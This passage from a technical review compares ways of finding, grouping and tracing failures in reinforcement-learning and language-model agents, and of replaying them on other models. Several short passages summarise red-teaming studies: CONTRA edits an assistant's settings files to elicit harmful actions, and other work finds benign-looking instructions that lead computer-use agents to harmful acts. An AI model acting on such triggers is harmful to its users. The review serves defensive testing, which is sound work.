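The strongest evidence for guided search comes from Uesato and colleagues, who trained a predictor on failures by earlier versions of the agent. They compared search guided by this predictor with random sampling on five driving agents and five humanoid agents, and reported median results.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
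| Episodes to first failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up in episodes | 198 | 3,100 |
| Speed-up in time, including predictor training | 27 | 61 |

Five agents per task is a small sample, but the two methods' results don't overlap. The slowest guided search on a humanoid took 56 episodes on average, and the fastest random search took 60,000. Both methods drew their configurations from the same distribution, which makes the comparison fair in an important respect.

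Rerunning the configurations that caused failures during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. That was 11 times as fast as random sampling, but the learned predictor was about 300 times as fast as rerunning.

The speed-up in time is smaller mainly because the humanoid's predictor took 70 minutes to train. Training and search together took 76 minutes, during which random sampling could have run about 1,800 episodes. For a humanoid that fell more often than once in 1,800 episodes, random sampling would probably have found the first fall sooner. Later falls take less time to find because the tester can reuse the predictor.

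Uesato and colleagues also deliberately made their agents unusually reliable. Training the driving agents on sharper bends cut their crash rate about twentyfold. Without that training, random sampling would have needed roughly 50 episodes to find a crash instead of 1,000, leaving much less room for a speed-up. The gain was also smaller when the aim was to estimate the failure probability p to within a factor of three, where guidance reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid.

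### New failures in 50 tests

Xu and colleagues compared methods by the number of new failures in 50 real runs, averaged over ten repetitions. They excluded failures already in the training log. DreamTest, their world-model surrogate, did best when they averaged the scores of ten separately trained models.

| Environment | Failure rate of logged configurations, re-run | New failures, random sampling | New failures, best DreamTest search |
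|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | at most 4.0 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 12.8% | at most 0.7 | 12.2 |

In the parking and humanoid tests, random sampling found about as many failures as the failure rates predict. As expected, guidance helped more where failures were rarer, with a gain of about 29 times for parking and at least 5 times for the humanoid.

In the driving experiment, 50 random tests should produce about six failures at a failure rate of 12.8%, but random sampling found fewer than one. Xu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Perhaps the random tests used a different mix of roads from the log. If six is the right figure, DreamTest's advantage over random sampling is about twofold rather than at least 17-fold, and the best earlier surrogate, which found 6.8 new failures, is hardly better than random sampling.

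The last column also shows the best result from three search algorithms, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which one would do best. Hill climbing did best on parking, while ranking a pool of random configurations did best on the other two. On driving, DreamTest found 12.2 new failures with ranking and 3.8 with a genetic algorithm. But on parking, even its weakest search found 6.6, about 13 times as many as random sampling.

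Guided search probably also finds more varied failures here. DreamTest's 12.2 driving failures fell into an average of 4.8 groups of similar behaviour. At the reported rate, random sampling found fewer than one failure on average, and therefore fewer than one group.

### The MDPFuzz replication

Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version guided by reward alone, not with random sampling, and concluded that adding a novelty rule helped. Mazouni and colleagues checked this conclusion in their replication and found serious bugs in the original code.

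In the group navigation game, the program stored a reference to each starting state in its pool instead of a copy. The state then changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, and tests that started from those were likely to end almost immediately. For the two-legged walker, about one mutation in five changed nothing. The reward-only version existed only for the walker, and it still calculated novelty scores that it didn't use. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that these unused calculations slowed down the reward-only version on every task in the original comparison.

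After Mazouni and colleagues fixed the bugs, the reward-only version found more failures on every original task except the driving simulator CARLA, or three of the four. They then rewrote both versions from the published description and added three tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft on the moon, and driving a taxi around a grid. Every method had 5,000 tests per task, including those the fuzzers use to fill their pools. They repeated each search five times, or three times for CARLA.

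Both versions of MDPFuzz found more failures than random sampling on six of the seven tasks. The reward-only version always found at least as many failures as the full version, and it found 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA. On every task except CARLA, the full version took more than twice as long, because it spent more time calculating novelty than testing the agent. The replication therefore supports guidance by reward, but not the novelty rule that was MDPFuzz's main contribution.

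On the seventh task, the moon lander, the fuzzers tied with random sampling. Guided search should have helped most there, because failures were rarest, at about 0.5% of starting conditions. To test whether the failures were too evenly scattered for guidance to help, Mazouni and colleagues ran the lander from 4 million evenly spaced starting conditions, and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. Perhaps the reward gave too little indication of where those regions were.

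The fuzzers found more failures than random sampling, but those failures weren't always more varied. In CARLA and the group navigation game, random sampling's failures were widely spread, while the fuzzers' failures were concentrated in particular clusters. This evidence is rough because it comes from two-dimensional maps of configurations that have up to 406 settings.

The number of tests also matters. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 0.5 new failures in 50 parking tests, the same as random sampling. But 50 tests give a fuzzer very little information to guide its search. In the replication, MDPFuzz used the first 1,000 tests just to fill its pool.

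### Even sampling and a language model's guesses

Mehta and colleagues' results seem to favour unguided testing. Their tool AIProbe samples evenly across the range of every setting, without using earlier results to choose what to test next. With 10,000 configurations, it found more distinct failures than either MDPFuzz or CureFuzz in four of five environments, although each fuzzer ran for 12 hours and tried many more configurations. In aircraft collision avoidance, AIProbe found 54 distinct failures, compared with 9 for MDPFuzz and 17 for CureFuzz.

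This comparison depends heavily on which configurations each method tested. The fuzzers modified a set of starting configurations, while AIProbe sampled the full ranges, including conditions that may be rare or impossible in use. The two-legged walker failed in 79% of AIProbe's configurations. At that rate, a random tester needs only one or two runs to find a failure, so guided search can do little better.

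They also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. The model received a description of the agent and its abilities. These are the failures of the standard agents:

| Environment | Even sampling | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 483 | 4,890 |
| Group navigation game | 139 | 137 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,238 | 7,885 |
| Lava maze | 6,815 | 8,793 |
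| Two-legged walker | 7,880 | 8,101 |

GPT-4o's configurations caused far more failures in two environments but covered a narrower range. In Flappy Bird, they reached 62% of the possible states, while sampling evenly reached 99.9%. In aircraft collision avoidance, they covered about one-eightieth as much as sampling evenly.

Some of the extra failures are probably not the agent's fault. The standard lava agent solved every solvable maze that AIProbe generated, so GPT-4o may have written more impossible mazes. The counts for even sampling are also inconsistent, because Mehta and colleagues report 54 aircraft failures in the comparison with the fuzzers and 483 in this one, without explaining the difference. GPT-4o's tenfold advantage in the aircraft environment is therefore uncertain.

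### Rules for a fair comparison

These studies suggest five rules.

- Leave out failures that the tester already had. On driving, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the training log. Counting the copies would make this search look much better than ranking, which found more than three times as many new failures.
- Run every proposed configuration on the current agent, because it may pass where the training log records a failure.
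- Count the cost of training the predictor and proposing configurations. The ten driving models took about ten hours to train, long enough for roughly 1,100 simulator runs. Random sampling would find up to 15 failures in that time at its reported rate, or about 140 at the rate in the log, compared with DreamTest's 12.2. The training is still worthwhile if the tester reuses the models many times or if each real run needs a physical car.
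- Include random sampling, and draw from the same set of allowed configurations. Otherwise a search can appear better just because it may use harsher conditions.
- Repeat the whole search many times. Random sampling's average of 0.5 parking failures comes from only about five failures in 500 tests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so DreamTest's advantage could be anywhere from 12-fold to 90-fold.

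The time needed to propose tests can vary greatly even with the same surrogate. DreamTest took under half an hour to choose and run 50 driving tests when it used ranking, but 30 to 40 hours when it used hill climbing. Most of the extra time went to failed attempts to change a road slightly while keeping it valid.

### Language-model agents

No published study appears to compare guided and random search with equal resources for language-model agents in varied environments. Nöther and colleagues didn't compare CONTRA with unguided edits. Huang and colleagues define a suitable measure, but their main experiments don't compare ProbeAgent's way of choosing tests with choosing them at random. They also warn that their failure counts for different agents come from adaptive searches and are not matched comparisons.

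Huang and colleagues ran 15 agents 18 times each on the same five environments, and the failure rates ranged from 22% to 94%. They had selected these environments because they separated strong agents from weak ones, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But a tester who samples randomly from a pool like this would find a failure within about five runs on average, so guidance could help only by finding more kinds of failure.

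Guided search can help more when an agent rarely fails or when each run is expensive. In the same experiment, the average run used between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens, depending on the agent. Building tests is also expensive because many candidates fail ProbeAgent's checks, so counting only the agent's runs would leave out much of the cost.

A search that uses a language model to propose conditions can have two advantages over random sampling. The model may propose conditions that tend to make agents fail even without feedback, as GPT-4o seemed to in some of AIProbe's environments, and the search may also improve by using results from earlier runs. CONTRA's success rate combines both effects. An easy way to separate them would be to set λ to 1 in its sampling formula, which would give every configuration in the archive the same chance of selection, whatever its score. If CONTRA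 still elicited about 39% of the target actions, using scores to guide selection would have added little.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fuller test would compare three ways of choosing conditions for the same agent:

1. Random draws from recorded use.
2. Proposals from a language model that sees no results.
3. Proposals from the same model after it sees the results of earlier runs.

Comparing random sampling with a model that proposes conditions without earlier test results would measure how much the model's existing knowledge helps. Giving the model those results would measure how much feedback adds. All three methods would need the same plausibility rules, test oracle and total budget, including the tokens spent on proposals and checks.

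The researchers should repeat the experiment with agents that fail in about 20%, 1% and 0.1% of ordinary runs, because the benefit of guided search probably depends on the failure rate. They should rerun every failure to remove those that happened by chance, then pool the rest and sort them by kind without knowing which method found them. Reporting all three measures at several search budgets would show whether guided search helps only at the start or keeps finding new kinds of failure.

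The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the results vary. If a search usually finds four failure groups, with a standard deviation of two, detecting an increase to six with 80% power would take about 16 searches per method. At 500 runs per search, comparing three methods would take 24,000 runs per agent. At up to a dollar per run, as on SWE-bench Verified, that would cost up to $24,000 per agent.

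Until someone runs this experiment, a tester can split runs equally between guided search and random sampling. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for estimating failure rates. If the guidance is useless, the tester needs at most about twice as many runs to find the first failure as with random sampling alone.

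## Grouping failures and tracing them to causes

A search can turn up a thousand failures that come from only a few defects. If 700 of the rebooking agent's failures come from the combination of a shared surname and a short list, and the other 300 come from confirming a change after a timeout, two repairs might remove them all.

Sorting failures by outcome can group together failures that have different causes. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) give the example of an airline agent that fails to change a booking. The agent may have misjudged whether the airline's rules allow the change, or judged correctly and then made the change wrongly. To separate such cases in 142 failed runs, they split each task into small subtasks and treated the first one that failed as the cause.

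### Grouping runs by behaviour

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, a tester can group failures by how the runs unfolded. Xu and colleagues, who built the world-model surrogate DreamTest, record one feature of each failed run at every step. This feature is the car's position in the parking task, the torso's height in the humanoid task, and the car's distance from the centre of the road in the driving task. They turn each run into a list of numbers, padding shorter runs with zeros, and use the k-means algorithm to sort the lists into k clusters of similar runs. A search covers a cluster if at least one new failure it finds falls in that cluster.

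The tester has to choose k, the number of clusters, and this choice can determine which search looks better. Suppose one search finds three crashes, all on left bends but at different speeds, and another finds one crash on a left bend and one on a right bend. With two clusters, left and right, the first search covers one and the second covers both. With four clusters, three for left bends at different speeds and one for right bends, the first search covers three and the second covers two.

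INDAGO, the earlier surrogate tool, picks a single number of clusters, k, using a measure of how well separated the clusters are. Xu and colleagues instead report the number of covered clusters for every k from 2 to 40. When each surrogate simply ranked a pool of random configurations, DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every k for parking and the humanoid. For driving, several older surrogates did better at small k and DreamTest did better at large k, so reporting a single k could have favoured either DreamTest or the older surrogates.

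Counting clusters can also show that a search keeps finding the same kind of failure. When DreamTest used a genetic algorithm, the few new driving failures it found covered an average of only 1.1 clusters per search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate was accurate enough to keep the search close to a known crash, while less accurate surrogates let it move away and find other kinds of crash.

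Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these clusters are only a proxy for causes. K-means compares runs step by step, so it can separate two cars that leave the road at the same kind of bend if one does so early in its run and the other late. It can also group humanoids that fall for different reasons, because their torso height may drop in the same way.

### Grouping explanations

The record of a language-model agent's run is mostly text, and two runs with the same mistake may have few words in common. ProbeAgent therefore groups the explanations that a language model writes for the failures. Each explanation has four parts. For the rebooking agent, one might look like this:

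- **Wrong or missing action:** the agent didn't compare flight numbers.
- **Point in the task:** after the lookup and before the booking change.
- **Trigger:** the lookup returned only one of two customers named Okafor.
- **Correction:** compare the flight number with the passenger's request before changing anything.

Huang and colleagues then group the explanations in five steps.

1. Convert each explanation, together with a summary of the failure, into an embedding.
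2. Subtract the average of all the embeddings and scale each result to length 1. The similarity of two failures is then the dot product of their embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1.
3. Link pairs with high similarity and leave pairs with low similarity unlinked. For pairs in between, ask a language model whether both failures have the same cause, but only if one is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.
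4. Split any group of linked failures that isn't close enough together.
5. Have a language model describe the error that each group shares, and test the description.

Subtracting the average matters because the texts all describe an agent failing at a task, and so all look alike. For 12 failures that people had sorted into three kinds, the mean similarity before subtraction was 0.70 within a kind and 0.66 between kinds. After subtraction, it was 0.03 within a kind and −0.14 between kinds, so the gap was more than three times as wide.

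The cut-offs in step 3 come from a sample of pairs that the language model has judged. The model must have judged at least 90% of the sampled pairs above the upper cut-off to be the same, and at least 98% of those below the lower cut-off to be different.

Step 4 is necessary because links can form chains. Failure A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C have nothing in common. ProbeAgent keeps a group only if

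average similarity within the group − highest similarity between any member and any outside failure ≥ μ

where μ is a margin, set to 0.02 in the main analysis. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.7, B and C 0.6, and A and C 0.1, while the closest outside failure has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them. The average within the group is 0.47, which is less than 0.5, so the group fails the test. ProbeAgent removes the weakest link, between B and C. The pair A and B now has an average of 0.7, and its closest outside failure is C at 0.6, so the pair stays together and C becomes a group of its own.

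In step 5, the description must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. "The agent changed the wrong booking" would fit the Okafor failures, but it would also fit a failure caused by an out-of-date record, so ProbeAgent would reject it. If ProbeAgent couldn't find a description that separates them, it would leave the group unresolved.

### How many kinds of failure there are

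ProbeAgent sorted its 1,244 failures into 565 groups and found acceptable descriptions for 536 of them. Several descriptions distinguish between different causes of the same result, such as a missing file. In one group, the agent kept planning a necessary call without making it. In another, it kept doing research until the run ended and never wrote the file.

To check the group descriptions, Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. A language model read the descriptions and matched each set-aside failure to one of them, or to none. It then compared the failure with one member of the chosen group, and judged that the two had the same cause in 88.5% of cases.

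This figure leaves out failures for which the model chose no description, so it doesn't show how many new failures the descriptions cover. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the explanations, helped group them and scored the result, so a mistake it makes consistently would not lower the score. In a small, more independent check, two people looked at 30 failures and accepted the assigned description 90% of the time. They rejected a similar description from another group 83% of the time.

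The number of groups depends heavily on the method, as results for the same 961 failures show.

| Method | Groups | Failures in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories, such as "incomplete work" | 8 | 264 |
| ProbeAgent without the group rule | 23 | 650 |
| ProbeAgent with a margin of 0.05 | 505 | 11 |

Without the group rule, chains of links merged two-thirds of the failures into one group, and agreement on held-out failures fell from 91.8% to 78.0%. The model's judgements of uncertain pairs seem to matter much less than this rule, since a version that used a single similarity cut-off and no such judgements scored 92.1%.

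A stricter margin splits the failures further. At 0.20, the 961 failures formed 665 groups, and only 38 of these contained more than one failure. Even in the main analysis, 361 of the 565 groups had a single member. Some of these may be separate defects, and others may share a defect with another group but have too narrow a description. The 536 descriptions are therefore not a count of defects, and a tester should report how their number changes with the margin, as Xu and colleagues do with k.

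### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

The groups are only as accurate as the explanations they are based on. A language model that reads a failed run can nearly always find something to blame, even if that thing didn't cause the failure. Huang and colleagues therefore test explanations on sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. For the rebooking agent, a sibling task might use a hotel system where two guests share a surname and the search returns only one of them.

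The same agent runs on each sibling, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake. ProbeAgent classifies the mistake as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search ended.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
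| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the standard for agent behaviour and 51% never recurred. This is a good reason to test a model's explanation before treating it as a diagnosis. Explanations that never recurred may still be correct, because they may apply to only one task or describe a mistake too rare to show up again. If the agent makes a mistake in 20% of runs, there is a 13% chance that it won't appear in any of three siblings with three runs each. If the agent makes the mistake in 5% of runs, that chance is 63%.

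A mistake can also recur when the explanation is wrong. ProbeAgent counts a sibling if the mistake appears in any of its runs. Suppose the rebooking agent skips the flight-number check in 30% of runs, whatever the lookup returns. With three runs per sibling, the mistake would appear in at least two of three siblings 73% of the time, and ProbeAgent would wrongly attribute it to the short list. Because every sibling keeps the trigger, the test can't show that the trigger causes the mistake. A tester could check this by also building siblings without the trigger, such as a hotel search that returns both guests.

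### Shrinking a failing configuration

Delta debugging finds the trigger by repeatedly removing parts of a failing test and keeping any smaller version that still fails, instead of asking a model to explain the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser and cut 95 user actions to 3. They also reduced an 896-line web page to a single tag in 57 tests, whereas removing one line at a time would have taken about 900.

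Suppose the rebooking agent fails in a configuration with eight unusual conditions:

1. Slow replies
2. Shared surname
3. Old booking records
4. A renamed field
5. A rate limit on flight searches
6. Short list
7. Fares in another currency
8. An email error

For now, the agent always fails when the shared surname and the short list are both present, and never otherwise. Removing a condition means setting it back to normal.

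- Test each half alone. Conditions 1–4 pass and so do 5–8, because each half contains only one of the two causes.
- Split the eight into four pairs and test each pair alone. All pass.
- Remove one pair at a time. Without conditions 3 and 4, the agent still fails, so those two are unnecessary. The same is true of 7 and 8.
- Split what remains, conditions 1, 2, 5 and 6, into single conditions. Each passes alone, but removing 1 and then 5 still leaves a failure.
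- Stop at the shared surname and the short list, since removing either makes the agent pass.

This takes 16 tests. With only eight conditions, removing them one at a time would take fewer, about 10. Delta debugging saves tests when a configuration has hundreds of parts, such as the records in a database, and only a few matter. The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single part makes the failure disappear. A different, smaller set of conditions might also cause the agent to fail.

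A real agent's results vary between runs, and a single wrong verdict can mislead the search. Suppose the rebooking agent has the failure rates invented for it earlier, from 0.1% with neither condition to 80% with both, and the other six conditions have no effect. With one run per test, the chance of getting all 16 verdicts right is only 22%. Running each test ten times, and counting it as a failure if at least five runs fail, raises this to 97% but takes 160 runs.

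*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of repeated runs. It tries smaller versions of the test quickly and repeats runs only to confirm one. If the confirmation fails, it goes back to an earlier version. Valle and colleagues tested it on an elevator system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that sometimes stopped the run from reaching the failure. Similarly, removing the rate limit might keep the rebooking agent from giving up before it reaches the booking change. The method doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result.

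The smaller configuration must also produce the same failure as the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), which presents a system for translating old COBOL programs, addresses this problem in software repair. It warns that a reduction guided only by pass or fail ignores differences in cause, so the smaller input may expose a different bug. For example, a search that starts from a failure involving the wrong Okafor's booking could end with a different one, such as a false confirmation after a timeout. Valle and colleagues guard against this by clustering the failures from repeated runs, then accepting a smaller test only if it reproduces a failure from the chosen cluster.

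Delta debugging already works on language-model agents that use websites. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) used it to look for the smallest part of a web page whose removal makes an agent fail. They took pages from successful runs, removed everything the agent had reported using, and continued only if the agent then failed in two separate runs. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, the search narrowed an average of 6.8 pieces of information to 1.9. In 80% of the 59 cases, removing one piece was enough to make the agent fail.

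Instead of running the whole task for every test, they checked whether the agent's next action matched the mistake it had made when all the pieces were missing. Each test then needs only one model call, but it could miss a removal that does harm only after that action.

### Locating the decisive step

Shrinking shows which conditions cause a failure, but the tester may also need to know where the agent went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, marks the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run, Who&When marked an early mistake that the agents later worked around by switching tools, while AgentRx's annotators chose a later step where an agent made up a file path.

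Finding this step by hand took the annotators more than 20 minutes per run on average. AgentRx automates the search by writing rules for the run from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far. It checks the rules at each step and gives the violations to a language model, which picks the decisive step. For example, when a shop's agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, one rule recounted them from the tool's reply and found a different number.

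Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with GPT-5. The table gives the share of runs where the program chose exactly the right step.

| Runs | Median length in steps | Model alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80% | 83% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 52% | 62% |

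The rules help most in customer service, perhaps because the shop has a written policy to check against. The best version also differs between rows, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use.

Newer models still often miss the step that caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long runs, which average 29. They identified the responsible agent more often, in 57% to 67% of the short runs and 57% to 82% of the long ones.

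Smaller models may encode more information about the cause of a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, and it found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt on the same model. The classifier learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning which steps the benchmark's annotators tend to choose.

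Some of the errors are probably in the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and found the labelled step uncertain in 14. Often the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that many wrong predictions fall on a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the answer. Such a prediction could still lead a tester to the right part of the run.

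DoVer tests the suspected step instead of relying on labels. It edits the plan or instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents from there. On two sets of web and file tasks, this turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the proposed causes.

The new run could also succeed by chance, so a tester should repeat it with and without the edit. If the rebooking agent changes the right booking in nine of ten edited runs and two of ten unedited ones, the edit very probably caused the improvement. Even then, the edited step may not be the only cause. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each make the same failed run succeed.

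## Whether failure conditions carry over to other models and scaffolds

An airline that finds 40 conditions in which its rebooking agent fails will want to keep them as a test set. It may change the model or scaffold within months, and the test set is useful only if the new agent has trouble with the same conditions. Searching also costs less if a cheaper model fails in the same conditions as an expensive one, because a tester can search with the cheaper model and run the expensive one only on the conditions the search finds.

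Three results can look like evidence that failures carry over. Suppose a short list and a shared surname make an airline's agent change the wrong booking, and the airline then switches models.

- The same configuration fails. The short list and the shared surname still lead to the wrong booking. Only this is transfer in the strict sense.
- The same kind of failure appears. The new model handles short lists well, but picks the wrong passenger when records are out of date.
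- The same search succeeds. A search on the new model finds only false confirmations after timeouts, so the saved tests from the old model are useless.

### Replaying failures on a later version of an agent

To test DreamTest, Xu and colleagues re-ran logged configurations on the final version of each agent. The results also show how well failures carry over between versions. They don't report how many recorded failures they re-ran, but multiplying the number of re-run configurations by the failure rate in each log gives an estimate.

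| Task | Recorded failures | Of these, now pass | Recorded passes | Of these, now fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 118 | 71 (60%) | about 4,430 | 20 (0.5%) |
| Humanoid | about 743 | 439 (59%) | about 9,920 | 406 (4%) |
| Driving | about 592 | 227 (38%) | about 4,570 | 291 (6%) |

In two of the three tasks, more than half the entries in a library of old failures would no longer have made the agent fail. The library would still have been a good place to look for failures, because parking configurations that failed in the log were about 90 times as likely to fail later as those that passed, and in the other two tasks the ratio was about ten. This is why a surrogate can learn from an agent's weaker versions.

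Some of the changes may be chance, because the humanoid and driving simulators contain randomness. If the agent hadn't changed, chance would turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. The humanoid's 439 and 406 fit that pattern, but they would also fit an agent that learned to handle some poses and forgot others. Running the final agent several times in each configuration would separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The parking changes are too lopsided to be chance. In driving, more failures appeared than vanished, so the final agent wasn't simply better than the earlier ones.

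### Replaying tests on different language models

Versions of one agent from a single training run have more in common than two language models do. Huang and colleagues sampled 20 environments that ProbeAgent had generated, evenly across its searches on different agents, and ran many agents in all of them. They left out sibling tasks because ProbeAgent builds those to reproduce a particular agent's mistake.

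Every agent failed in ten of the 20 environments, but some of this apparently very strong transfer may come from faulty tests. The reference solutions passed in all nine such environments that Huang and colleagues audited, so those tasks are possible. However, the builder that produces the reference solutions has access to the exact format the checker expects, while the agents have only the instructions, which sometimes leave the format unclear.

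The 18-run comparison of agents came from the other ten environments. Eight were kept because they separated strong agents from weak ones, and five of these were run on enough agents. Kimi K3 failed least often, in 22.2% of its runs (95% interval 9–45%), and GPT-5.4-nano most often, in 94.4% (74–99%). These intervals are wide, and 12 of the 18 runs come from two environments.

This range also exaggerates how much the agents differ. If all eight environments behaved like these five, adding back the ten that every agent failed would change the range to about 65–98%. Related agents were harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 had different outcomes in seven of the 18 trials, split six to one, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed no clear difference between two scaffolds, though 18 trials would reveal only a large one.

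These rates are totals for each agent tested, so they don't show how often a test found on one agent made another fail. Jones and colleagues come closer to measuring this for computer-use agents. They had people check 117 harmless-looking instructions that had led to harmful actions, then tried them on other agents. They report that the instructions consistently elicited harmful behaviour across a broad set of models. However, the search varied the instruction, and conditions such as slow replies might transfer better or worse.

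A single model update can also remove a failure. *SINGED* (2026) tests whether agents choose software that gives correct outputs but has hidden harmful effects. Using the same scaffold and a procedure that had the agent compare every candidate, MiniMax M2.5 failed in 17 of 18 runs and its successor, M3, failed in none of 18. M3 still failed four times under another procedure. *SINGED* studies an attack, but a library of failures found under non-adversarial conditions could go out of date just as suddenly.

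Results on single prompts suggest that different models often fail on the same inputs. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) measures this with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs. On three programming tasks, φ ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. At those values, if two models each fail on 20% of inputs, the second fails on 43% to 62% of the inputs the first fails on. Much of that overlap may come from problems that are hard for any model, which are less useful to a tester looking for a particular weakness.

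### The same kind of failure in different agents

Only 27 of ProbeAgent's 565 failure groups contain failures from more than one combination of model and scaffold. In one of these groups, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max both kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the required file.

Because 361 of the groups contain a single failure, they can't be shared. The 27 shared groups are 13% of the 204 that contain at least two failures. The searches also collected very different numbers of failures, and a small search can miss a kind of failure that the agent has. Suppose 2% of every agent's failures are of one kind. The search on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one scaffold collected 143 failures, which gives it a 94% chance of including that kind at least once. With the 11 failures collected from Claude Opus 4.8, the chance is 20%.

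The count depends even more on how finely the method divides failures. Two rebooking agents may both skip the flight-number check, one after a short list and the other after an out-of-date record. A broad grouping puts both failures under "changed a booking without checking it", and a fine grouping separates them by trigger, so the agents no longer share anything. Huang and colleagues grouped the same 961 failures in several ways:

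| Grouping | Groups | Shared groups |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on similarity within a group | 23 | 4 |
| Margin of 0.05 | 505 | 11 |
| Margin of 0.20 | 665 | 0 |

In the full set of 1,244 failures, tightening the margin from 0.02 to 0.05 cut the number of shared groups from 27 to 13. Very broad grouping can also make the count misleadingly low. One of the 23 groups holds 650 failures, far more than any single agent produced, so most failures are in shared groups even though only four of the groups are shared. The share of failures in shared groups would be more informative than the number of shared groups.

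Comparing pairs of agents at a fixed margin avoids part of this problem. Huang and colleagues picked nine related pairs, three with different versions of GPT-5.6 in the same scaffold and six with Claude Sonnet 5 in different scaffolds. Four of the nine (44%) shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14%). Two of the three GPT-5.6 pairs shared a group, but only two of the six Claude Sonnet 5 pairs did. Changing the scaffold may therefore change the failures as much as changing the model version, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

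The related pairs had an advantage because their searches started from the same four tasks with the same settings. Other pairs probably had fewer tasks in common, so they had fewer chances to make the same mistake. Some shared failures also came from runs that hit the time limit. When Huang and colleagues counted only completed runs, just one scaffold pair still shared a group.

### The same search on each model

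Nöther and colleagues ran CONTRA, their search through a personal assistant's settings files, separately on five models. Each search looked for settings that led to one of 77 harmful actions across 25 skills.

| Model | Target actions elicited | Skills with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 75.3% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.8% | 72% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 45.5% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.0% | 80% |
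| GLM-4.7-Flash | 32.5% | 72% |

They conclude that the risk is general rather than specific to one model, and the results support this for the five models tested. The search's success rates differ less between models when counted by skill than by action, because each skill has about three target actions and a success on any one of them counts as a success for the skill. When counted by action, the search succeeded more than twice as often on Ministral as on GLM.

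None of this shows that a configuration found on one model works on another. CONTRA starts a new search each time and adapts its changes to the model's responses, so it could reach the same action through different files on each model. A tester can expect the search method to be useful on the next model, but can't assume that the saved configurations will be. The same goes for MCP-Injector's mix of tool faults. Iannillo and colleagues tested two models with it, and the larger one didn't keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one.

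### Searching for conditions where only one agent fails

An airline about to replace its agent may care most about failures that the old agent didn't have. Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing, which extends adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely conditions in which a new system fails and a baseline system doesn't.

It runs two simulators side by side, identical except that one contains the new system and the other the baseline. Both receive the same random seed at every step, so they produce the same disturbances until the two systems behave differently. The search then adds up three parts of a reward:

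- For the new system, +R if it fails, or minus its miss distance if it doesn't.
- For the baseline, −R if it fails, or plus its miss distance if it doesn't.
- The log probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators.

If both systems fail, the two R terms cancel, so the condition scores low. R has to be large, because otherwise a run in which neither system fails but the baseline stays much further from danger could score higher than a failure of the new system.

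A simpler approach is to search for failures of the new system and replay them on the old one. Lee and colleagues consider this weaker because the search doesn't take the old system's performance into account and may use its whole budget on conditions where both systems fail.

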